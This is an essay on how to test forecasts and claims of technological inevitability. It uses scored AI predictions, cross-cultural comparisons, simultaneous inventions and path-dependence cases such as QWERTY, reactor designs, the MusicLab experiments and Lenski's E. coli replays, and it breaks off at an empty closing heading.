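Trend forecasts work best when people have measured the same thing consistently for a long time, and when the forecast covers a shorter period than the data. They also need an accurate starting figure. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and expected the annual gain to exceed a year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Above all, whatever drives the trend has to continue. The doomsday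 equation's forecast failed because families became smaller.

### AI forecasts that have come due

Many recent forecasts about AI are precise enough to score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. Half credit makes a bigger difference for the 2025 predictions, raising the rate from 20% to 45%.

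The forecasters grade themselves, but they publish their reasons and don't change the original wording. Their most common mistake was timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They did best on companies and products, scoring 75% with half credit, and worst on geopolitics and investment, scoring 38%. Adoption may therefore be easier to predict over one year than over thirty, although these categories contain only four to ten predictions each.

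In a larger test, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
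| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, except in cybersecurity, where they expected much slower progress than occurred. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that suggested their models could be used for attacks. The forecasters also greatly underestimated revenue, partly because their starting figure was out of date and partly because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, when many had expected it to double or triple. They overestimated public concern, which barely rose.

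The forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch doubted at first that faulty questions explained this. But according to Epoch's later page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had checked rejected correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower the scores and familiar problems raise them, so the overestimate is weak evidence about whether the forecasters expected too much of AI.

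Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this to happen later. Someone can therefore predict next year's test scores accurately without being better at predicting the next decade, because people with the same short-term forecasts disagree about how much the tests matter.

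The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. A public scorecard of eight of its main predictions, drawn up two years later, rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Models have become much better at professional work, as Aschenbrenner expected, and investment has grown even faster than he predicted. Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency has roughly matched his estimate of about threefold a year for each.

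He was wrong to predict that freely available models would fade as companies kept their methods secret. The best of these models, mostly Chinese, are only months behind the leading ones. He was right in the narrower sense that the most capable models would remain private, but his argument for guarding them as national secrets depends on a longer lead.

The scorecard left open his prediction that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher, because nobody had yet shown a model carrying out research by itself from start to finish. That reason looks weaker now that AI has found proofs and algorithms that specialists had sought for decades. But in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the prediction remains open. The two predictions of his that nobody can grade yet, an intelligence explosion between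 2027 and 2029 and superintelligence giving one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s, are also the furthest from any measured trend.

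## Comparing separate histories

A record of past predictions shows how often forecasters were right, but not whether events could have gone another way. Nobody can rerun history to find out, but researchers can compare societies or inventors that had little contact with one another. If a sequence of stages is necessary, everyone who reached the last stage should have passed through the earlier ones in the same order.

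Agreement between societies' histories is stronger evidence of inevitability when many orders were possible. Four inventions can arrive in 24 orders. If all 24 were equally likely, two societies would match by luck one time in 24, and three would match one time in 576. But this calculation assumes that the societies developed separately. If the second learned the inventions from the first, the two histories count as one. Francis Galton raised this objection in 1889 to an early comparison of marriage customs, and anthropologists still call it Galton's problem.

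### Reading an order from a table of traits

For most societies without writing, nobody knows when each institution appeared. Researchers use Guttman scaling to try to infer the order from the institutions societies have now. The sociologist Louis Guttman devised the method in the 1940s for questionnaires. In an arithmetic test, for example, nearly everyone who can do long division can also add, so the questions form a scale.

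In a 1970 study, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro applied the method to 100 societies. He recorded which of several hundred traits each society had and ranked the societies by how many they had. Murdock and a colleague, who checked his results by other methods on 186 societies, called his work a noteworthy exception in a field that had rarely tested its sequences.

Here is an invented example with five societies and four traits:

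| Society | Village leader | Full-time craft workers | Taxes | Written laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | yes | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In a perfect scale, any society with a trait also has every trait to its left. Society D breaks the pattern because it has taxes but no full-time craft workers. Changing one cell would repair it, so there is one error:

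reproducibility = 1 − errors/(societies × traits) = 1 − 1/(5 × 4) = 0.95

Researchers usually accept a scale if its reproducibility is 0.90 or above. Another common rule for counting errors compares D with the pattern expected of a society with two traits, which gives two errors and a reproducibility of exactly 0.90.

These figures look better than they are because very common and very rare traits raise the score whether or not there is any sequence. Guessing the more common answer for each trait would get 15 of the 20 cells right, or 0.75.

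A more basic problem is that the table contains no dates. Most households with a landline telephone also have a mobile, while many have only a mobile. A Guttman scale of households would therefore put the mobile phone first, although landlines are about a century older. *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales* compares such reasoning to the discredited idea that the most widespread traits must be the oldest. The paper recorded 24 traits in 40 Mexican communities and the order in which each community acquired them, and it questioned the method on logical and empirical grounds. A high score cannot establish the order in which the traits appeared, but a good scale is still useful evidence, because a proposed order that many living societies violate is probably wrong.

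Carneiro never published his full database. Researchers recently found it in the archives of the American Museum of Natural History and digitised it, according to a talk at the Cultural Evolution Society (2024). The online version, D-PLACE's *Robert L. Carneiro's Dataset (6th edition)*, covers 618 practices in 72 societies. Others can now use it to test his sequences with better methods.

### Political change on a family tree

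A family tree of languages is one way to put time back into the comparison. In *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia*, Currie, Greenhill and colleagues (2010) used a tree of 84 societies that speak Austronesian languages, which are found from Madagascar to Easter Island. They sorted the societies by the number of levels of authority above the local community: none meant no leader beyond the village, one meant a simple chiefdom, two a complex chiefdom, and three or more a state.

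They then compared six models of how societies change. One model allowed a society to gain or lose only one level at a time, while others allowed larger jumps. They calculated how well each model accounted for the present positions of chiefdoms and states on the tree. If states often had leaderless societies as their closest relatives, for instance, a model with larger jumps would do well.

The model in which societies rose or fell one level at a time fitted best. A model in which they rose one level at a time but could fall several at once fitted almost as well. Currie and colleagues concluded that large upward jumps had not occurred in these societies.

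This is evidence for an ordered sequence, and stronger evidence than a Guttman scale can provide. Part of the order follows from the definitions, since a hierarchy with three levels has to contain two. But a conqueror could in principle add two levels at once, and that seems not to have happened. The study does not support the claim that societies must reach the last stage, because they lost levels as well as gaining them, and many never became states.

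The histories were also not entirely separate. Most Polynesian islands were uninhabited before the settlers arrived, which makes them unusually good cases, but rulers in Java adopted ideas about kingship from India. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which researchers could still recover a family tree when societies borrowed about 15% of their traits every thousand years. This supports the tree, but is less reassuring about political institutions, which may spread between neighbours much more easily than basic words do. Razib, in *The rise and crash of civilizations*, adds that all these peoples were seafarers, and that states on continents may rise and fall differently.

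### A single dimension of complexity

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used their databank, Seshat, to compare 414 societies that occupied 30 places around the world over roughly 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and money.

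They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measurements that captures as much of their variation as possible. One such sum captured 77% of the variation in all nine characteristics. If the nine had been unrelated, it would have captured about 11%.

Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern held on different continents. They left out one region at a time, used the others to estimate how the nine characteristics are related, and then predicted each characteristic in the missing region from the other eight. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.62 over all regions, 0.91 for North America and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. North America is the most informative case because its societies had almost no contact with Eurasia before 1492, but it contributed only 11 societies.

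Large societies on different continents therefore came to resemble one another. This is evidence of convergence but not of a fixed order, because two societies can have the same total score after acquiring writing and money in opposite orders. Turchin and colleagues also found frequent, sometimes dramatic, declines in most places, and long quiet periods broken by sudden rises. These rises do not contradict the single steps in the Pacific, since data taken once a century cannot show whether a society skipped a step or took two in quick succession.

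In a 2018 letter, Tosh and colleagues argued that population density should be one of the dimensions, that an earlier study had found a second component, and that the treatment of missing data was unsound. About 3,700 of the 21,000 values were missing, and the researchers had filled them in statistically. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues replied that a small, simple society with plenty of food can be very densely populated. They said that the earlier study had mostly covered small societies and that its second component separated farmers from mobile foragers. They also pointed to checks showing that their result did not depend on how they filled the gaps.

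The reply deals well with density but less well with the second component. Data on governments, armies and coins will tend to yield a single dimension of state-building. Turchin and colleagues themselves mention the intricate marriage rules of the Aranda in Australia, a kind of complexity that their measure leaves out. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found that a revised version of the data fitted two broad types with five smaller groups inside them, which looks less like a single scale.

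Missing data do more harm when the question is which of two things came first. Another study based on Seshat concluded that gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had grown complex. Beheim and Willard (2019) pointed out that the study had recorded missing observations as known absences, and that these made up 61% of the data on such gods. Early societies leave fewer records, so their gods are likely to seem to have appeared later than they did. After even a minimal correction for this, the gods appeared before societies grew complex. The original team retracted the study in 2021 and later defended its conclusion with a new analysis.

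More studies that draw on the same source would not settle such disputes. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which used the Seshat database. If those six agree, it may be because they share Seshat's errors.

### What a skipped stage shows

The biologist Mark Pagel found the Austronesian result intuitive. "You don't start with a sundial and move straight to a wristwatch," he told Curry in *How Societies Slowly Rise—and Suddenly Fall*. An inventor probably couldn't make that jump, but a society that has neither device can skip the sundial by buying wristwatches from abroad.

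A skipped stage can refute the claim that every country must go through that stage, or the claim that the later technology could not have been invented without it. The spread of mobile phones refutes only the first claim about landlines. Many people got mobile phones without ever having had a landline, but the engineers who built the first mobile networks worked in countries full of landlines and connected the new phones to them.

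Stronger evidence that a stage is unnecessary comes from a society that skipped it in a separate history. The Incas ruled perhaps ten million people without writing in the usual sense. They had no contact with Eurasia, so they were not relying on anyone else's writing, and their empire shows that a large state can do without it. They did keep records on knotted cords, so large states may still need some way of recording numbers. The Moon landing is a similar case, because it came before any space station. Societies that went through a stage are weaker evidence that it is necessary, however many there are, because they may just have found it convenient.

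### Outcomes that arrived more than once

Farming is the best evidence for large-scale convergence. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that people domesticated plants and settled in villages independently in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds. Cities followed in many of these regions. In a 1966 book, the archaeologist Robert Adams compared early Mesopotamia with central Mexico before the Spanish conquest and found them "fundamentally similar", though with important differences (recounted in Peregrine 2004, *Cross-Cultural Approaches in Archaeology*).

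Even the dozen cases of farming had a common cause, since each began after the climate became more stable at the end of the last Ice Age. They show that people in many places would start to farm under those conditions, not that they would have done so in any climate. Many other societies never took up farming on their own.

The trend towards larger societies also may not mean that every society must eventually become large. In *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021) think rises in complexity have been more common than falls, and suggest war as one reason, because larger and better organised groups defeat smaller ones. If so, large states could spread over most of the world even if nothing in a small society's own development pushed it to become a large state.

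### Simultaneous inventions

People have long pointed to single inventions that several inventors thought of independently sooner or later around the same period. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at almost the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such inventions and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

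In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that all discoveries are in principle "multiples" and that "singletons", which only one person made, are the ones that need special explanation. One of his examples, given in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made without knowing of his work. Many singletons may look unique only because everyone else stopped working on the problem once someone had published. The idea of multiple discovery is itself an example, since Merton (1963) noted that writers of every kind had proposed it repeatedly for a century and a half.

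Merton was right that publication hides duplicate discoveries. But if we assume that every discovery with one known discoverer would have been made by others had they not been interrupted, no list of such discoveries can be evidence against the theory.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in the late 1970s that chance could explain the pattern. Suppose many people are looking for inventions, and each possible invention has the same small chance of occurring to any of them. The number of people who independently find it then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the probability that exactly k people make an invention is

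P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

The table uses an average of one discovery per possible invention. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this comparison in 1963, using 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied.

| Independent discoverers | Predicted share | Expected among 1,000 possible inventions | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 368 | cannot be observed |
| 1 | 36.8% | 368 | not in his sample |
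| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 4 | 17 |

If possible inventions have an average of one discoverer each, about 37% are never made, 37% are made once and 26% are made more than once. A world with hundreds of duplicates can therefore also have hundreds of possible inventions that nobody made. If nearly every invention were bound to be found, most would be made more than once. With an average of three discoverers, people would miss only 5% of inventions, and 80% would have more than one inventor.

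The model fits Merton's pairs and triples well, but he had four times as many cases with five or more discoverers as it predicts, probably because some discoveries are much easier or more attractive than others, so a single average doesn't describe them all. The first row is also only an inference, because nobody can count inventions that were never made. Late inventions give some idea of them. The science writer Matt Ridley mentions the wheeled suitcase, for which Bernard Sadow sought a patent in 1970, long after wheels and suitcases had become common.

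### How often people really duplicate each other

A list of famous duplicate discoveries cannot show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from a whole field instead. The best data come from structural biology, where scientists submit the shape of a protein to a shared databank before they publish, and the databank usually keeps it confidential until then. The submissions show that two teams had been working on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate of about 2.5% per project, although 63% of respondents had been beaten to a result at least once. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patent applications.

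Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer had given up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is

0.98²⁰ = 67% or 0.97²⁰ = 54%

For an idea with a 10% chance each year, it is only 12%. Important ideas probably have a higher rate. The most popular group of related proteins attracted nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that the main discoveries are fairly safe but the details are not, and that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

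That seems right, though the calculation assumes a constant yearly chance. That chance may rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

Wars have created a few partly separate histories of research. During the First World War, scientists' citations of recent work from the enemy side fell by 85% from their prewar level, and the two sides' papers became less similar in subject. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities over decades. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis said that Soviet researchers had already done much work on a kind of problem that had defeated him for 20 years. If each discovery followed automatically from existing knowledge, two groups that started with the same knowledge should have produced much more similar research.

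### Contact, labels and use

Most simultaneous inventors worked in similar circumstances. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, knew the same telegraph technology and hoped to sell to the same customers. Their near tie is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on either man, but poor evidence that a society with different science and markets would have invented one.

The number of duplicates also depends on what counts as the same invention. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) requires only that the results be "similar". Edison and Joseph Swan both made light bulbs, but Edison's thin, high-resistance filament was better suited to lighting a whole district from one power station. Newton and Leibniz used different notations for calculus, and British mathematicians who kept to Newton's lagged behind the rest of Europe for about a century. A loose definition makes an outcome look inevitable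 because it ignores differences that mattered later. The protein and patent studies use narrower definitions, which is one reason their rates of duplication are so low.

An invention can also appear in several places without people using it in the same way, as with the wheels on Aztec toys. By 1940 physicists in several countries understood that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible, but by 1945 only the United States, with British and Canadian help, had built one. Building it depended on a government willing to spend about two billion dollars during a war. Lists of simultaneous inventions record who had an idea but not whether anyone put it to use.

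### AI developers as separate histories

Mechanize's founders used simultaneous inventions to argue that nobody can stop AI. Similar AI models released by several companies within months of one another look like such inventions, and they show that no single company is indispensable. But they count as little more than one case in testing whether any technological society would build such systems, because the companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff, train on much of the same text and buy chips from the same few suppliers.

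Independence also matters when forecasting whether a technology will arrive. Suppose five developers each have a 50% chance of failing to reach some goal. If their chances are independent, all five fail about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same method, and it works either for everyone or for no one, all five fail 50% of the time. A forecaster who wrongly treats the developers as independent will be too confident that at least one will succeed, and will underestimate how much a chip shortage or a decision by a few governments could affect them all.

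AI companies could make a better test possible by copying the structural biologists. Each could deposit dated, confidential descriptions of its discoveries with an outsider, who would count how many discoveries only one company had made and how many several companies had made before anyone published. A high rate of duplicates would show that the next step is obvious to people with this shared background. A low rate would mean that progress depends more on who happens to be working on what.

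Biological evolution provides a much more separate history for comparing the order in which abilities appear. Animals could recognise objects by sight hundreds of millions of years before anyone played chess. Computers acquired these abilities in the opposite order. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but programs could not reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs until the 2010s. AI therefore does not have to acquire abilities in the order that evolution did. Models built with today's shared methods may still acquire them in a predictable order. Researchers could check this with a Guttman scale of the models' test results, since the release dates are known.

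## Testing for path dependence

Comparing separate histories can reveal convergence. Testing for path dependence means asking whether small early events could have changed the result. A game with coloured balls shows how this can happen.

### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. The process is named after the mathematician George Pólya.

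Every red draw makes the next red draw more likely. The table shows the first two draws.

| Draws | Probability |
|---|---|
| red, red | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| red, blue | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| blue, red | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| blue, blue | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

Zero, one and two red draws therefore each have a probability of 1/3. More generally, after n draws, any particular sequence with r reds and b blues has a probability of r! b!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(r! b!) such sequences, so every possible number of reds has a probability of 1/(n + 1). When the urn holds 100 balls, the red share is as likely to be 1% as 50% or 99%.

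The share still settles down. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but once there are 1,000 balls, another draw changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the first ball drawn is red, there is a 75% chance that red will end up with more than half the urn. Someone who first saw the urn when it was steadily 80% red might look for a reason red was better, even though none exists.

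Both colours survive in this game because the chance of drawing red rises only in proportion to red's share. Suppose instead that it rises faster, so that a share s gives a chance of s²/(s² + (1 − s)²). Red then has a 69% chance of the next draw with 60% of the balls, and a 94% chance with 80%. One colour ends up with nearly all the balls, but nobody can know beforehand which it will be.

### Arthur's competing technologies

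The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how ordinary buyers could produce a similar result. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of his influential 1989 article, describes two new technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The technologies have increasing returns, which means that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. One reason is that makers improve a product as they gain experience with it, and another is compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge if connecting lines also use it.

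Suppose that some buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, while the others value A at 6 and B at 10. Each adoption adds 0.1 to that technology's value for later buyers. At first everyone buys their favourite, and each sale is equally likely to go to A or B, so the lead moves up and down at random. But if B gets more than 40 adopters ahead, its extra users add more than 4 to its value, and even buyers who would have preferred A choose B. Its lead then grows with every sale. On average, one technology gains that decisive lead after about 1,700 adoptions. If each adoption adds 1 instead of 0.1, it takes about 25.

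Under diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric dams use up the best sites. A technology that gets ahead then loses buyers to its rival, and the market ends up split about evenly whatever order the buyers came in. Small early events affect the final split only under increasing returns.

Arthur's model shows that lock-in is possible but doesn't show that it is common. If the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies can survive. The model also leaves out owners who could sell their technology at a loss to build an early lead. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had developed them as much, but this is very hard to check because those decades of development never happened.

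### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 of them, and rivals were soon selling typewriters that had no type bars to jam. One keyboard, the "Ideal", had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of typewriters without type bars began offering QWERTY as well.

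David's explanation was touch typing, which typists developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the layout that most typists knew, so QWERTY became more useful as it spread. Manufacturers could change layouts cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. They suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

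The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no good evidence that Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY. They retold the case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes their long search for the Navy's report on an experiment comparing the two. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But nothing showed that the two groups were comparable. The Navy also measured the Dvorak typists' gain from their first test to their last, but measured the QWERTY typists' gain from the average of their first four tests to the average of their last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, who later tested the keyboards for the US government, Dvorak himself ran the Navy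 experiment.

In Strong's test, published in 1956, ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who were practising on QWERTY. The experiment was small but better than the Navy's. Since all 20 typists had learned QWERTY first, the test is good evidence about whether an office should have retrained its staff, but not about which layout a beginner should learn.

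Three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. If the advantage is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist must do about 2,100 hours' worth of typing to recover the time. At four hours a day, that is about two years of work. A beginner has nothing to unlearn and would benefit at once if employers had Dvorak machines.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that computers can switch layouts for free, yet few users do. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they leave out retraining, the cost David thought important. Their objection to the ten-day figure is much stronger. David argued that employers would not pay to train typists who might leave, but an employer who recovered the cost in ten days would profit from any typist who stayed a month.

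Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, challenge the idea that the QWERTY layout was an accident. On the early machines, some type bars had to hang next to each other, and Sholes chose letters for them that rarely occur together in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words long, QWERTY produces 146 of these risky pairs, while Dvorak's layout on the same machine would have produced 2,358. QWERTY was therefore very well suited to the early machines, but offices stopped using them long ago.

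This explains why Sholes chose the layout but not why people kept it. Galbraith and Kay think it lasted on its merits, partly because it makes typists alternate hands, though their comparison covers only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triplets. They also found that Sholes could have swapped some letters, such as V and J, without causing many more jams. A letter they found in the archives suggests that uniformity mattered to the people involved. In November 1872, Sholes's partner James Densmore, who had just started using a new arrangement of keys, wrote that the change made little difference but that it was better to have all the machines alike.

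### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the argument over path dependence comes from using the term for several different claims. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three of them in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*.

| Degree | Meaning | What it would mean for QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events affected the result, but the result is no worse than the alternatives | Another layout could have won and would have been about as good |
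| Second | The result turned out worse, but nobody could have known this at the time | Dvorak is better, but nobody knew this when typists settled on QWERTY |
| Third | People knew of a better alternative that they could have achieved, and did not take it | Switching to Dvorak was, or is, clearly worth the cost |

Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error, and the evidence for it in the case of QWERTY is poor. That matters to economists who disagree about whether markets choose well. But someone testing a claim of inevitability needs to show only first-degree path dependence, because an outcome that could easily have been different was not inevitable, however good it is. QWERTY very probably meets that standard, since Sholes had several workable arrangements to choose from and the one he picked is still on billions of devices.

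Lock-in can also end. In 1886, railways across the American South moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track within about two days so that their trains could run on northern lines. The change was expensive, but it only required a few companies to agree on a date, and millions of typists cannot coordinate a switch to a new keyboard that way.

Laboratory markets suggest that people can avoid lock-in to an inferior technology. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes an experiment in which participants chose between two competing platforms. In 60 rounds of competition, they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a large head start. Klein goes too far in taking this as a reason to think such effects have no economic importance. Even if the 60 rounds were independent, the result would be compatible with a lock-in rate of about 5%, and the participants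 didn't have to give up a skill that took years to learn.

### Light-water reactors

In a 1990 study, the economist Robin Cowan argued that nuclear power had become locked in to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core and slow neutrons. The US Navy chose this design for submarines because it was compact. American companies then adapted it for power stations, and their experience with it, along with government support, gave it a lead over designs that might have suited power stations better.

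Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. According to a history of the industry quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make their gas-graphite design the world's standard. They sold the last one in 1967, and by the end of 1975 light water dominated the market, with only Canada's heavy-water design left as a possible competitor.

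The reactor case is stronger evidence of path dependence than the keyboard, because an identifiable early decision served a purpose other than generating cheap electricity. The survival of the Canadian reactors also shows that a different design could work commercially. However, the Soviet Union developed similar water-cooled reactors for its own submarines and power stations, alongside a graphite design. Engineers in a partly separate programme thus arrived at much the same design, perhaps because they too had started with submarines. Nobody has shown that another reactor would have been cheaper after equal investment, so it remains an open question, as with the keyboard, whether the choice was an avoidable error.

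### Running the same market eight times

Historians see only one outcome of each competition, but an experiment can run the same competition many times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website in the mid-2000s where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The study used their downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who did not know what others had chosen.

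The other participants also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The website assigned them at random to one of eight "worlds", which all began with no downloads and then developed separately. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random positions in a grid, and in the second in a list with the most popular at the top.

In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. Hits therefore emerged consistently, but which songs became hits was much less consistent. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later cited a song that ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. The ranked list made the results more unequal and harder to predict.

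The songs and the kinds of people were the same everywhere, so more research on either could not have removed this uncertainty. A forecaster could still have predicted with confidence that there would be hits, and named the few songs that were unlikely to fail.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested how much false information could change which songs became popular. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, they reversed the popularity figures so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, so quality still had some influence.

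Listeners could download as many songs as they liked, and one song's success did not make its rivals harder to use. Technologies with strong compatibility effects could be even less predictable than songs. On the other hand, a company choosing a reactor has far more reason than a teenager choosing a song to check whether the popular option is any good.

### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

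In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. Every day his team moved a small part of each population to a fresh flask, and every 500 generations they froze a sample that they could later revive. The flasks contained a little glucose for the bacteria to eat and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

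Much of what followed was repeatable. All 12 populations came to grow faster on glucose, and their cells became larger. But only one population began to use the citrate, after about 31,500 generations.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski described two possible explanations in 2008. The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To test these explanations, they revived samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users.

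In three sets of replays, 17 of about 3,200 cultures evolved the ability to use citrate, all of them from samples taken at 20,000 generations or later. Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion from the first 15,000 generations. Some mutation before generation 20,000 had evidently made the ability easier to acquire, but not certain, since most of the late samples failed to evolve it again.

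In a later experiment in 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich gave *E. coli* much longer to live on citrate after the glucose ran out. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, some in as few as 12 generations. The ability therefore depended on a lucky history under Lenski's daily routine, but arose repeatedly when the conditions favoured it more strongly. A claim that an outcome was inevitable or accidental needs to include the conditions under which it is supposed to hold.

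### Four questions for a forecast

These cases suggest what to ask when a forecast treats one technology's victory as certain:

- Does the technology gain an advantage as more people use it, and does that advantage keep growing?
- How much would it cost to switch, and could the people who would have to pay agree to do so?
- Have rivals survived anywhere, especially where they had separate funding?
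- Could a different early event, one that might easily have happened, have changed the result?

The last question is the hardest because it requires a judgement about events that did not happen. It is easier to answer when the early event had little to do with the technology's merits, as with submarines and power stations.

Something similar happened in modern AI. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks, which need huge numbers of simple calculations done at once. Ordinary processors did this poorly. Graphics chips did it well, but companies had developed them for video games. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats.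 A year later, researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

Allan Dafoe used the same delay as evidence that neural networks were bound to succeed once computing was cheap enough. Both readings fit the history. Dafoe's is more convincing about whether someone would eventually have made neural networks work, since many people wanted fast parallel computing for reasons other than games, while Hooker's is more convincing about when they succeeded and which other methods researchers neglected in the meantime.

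### Whether AI is locked in to one design

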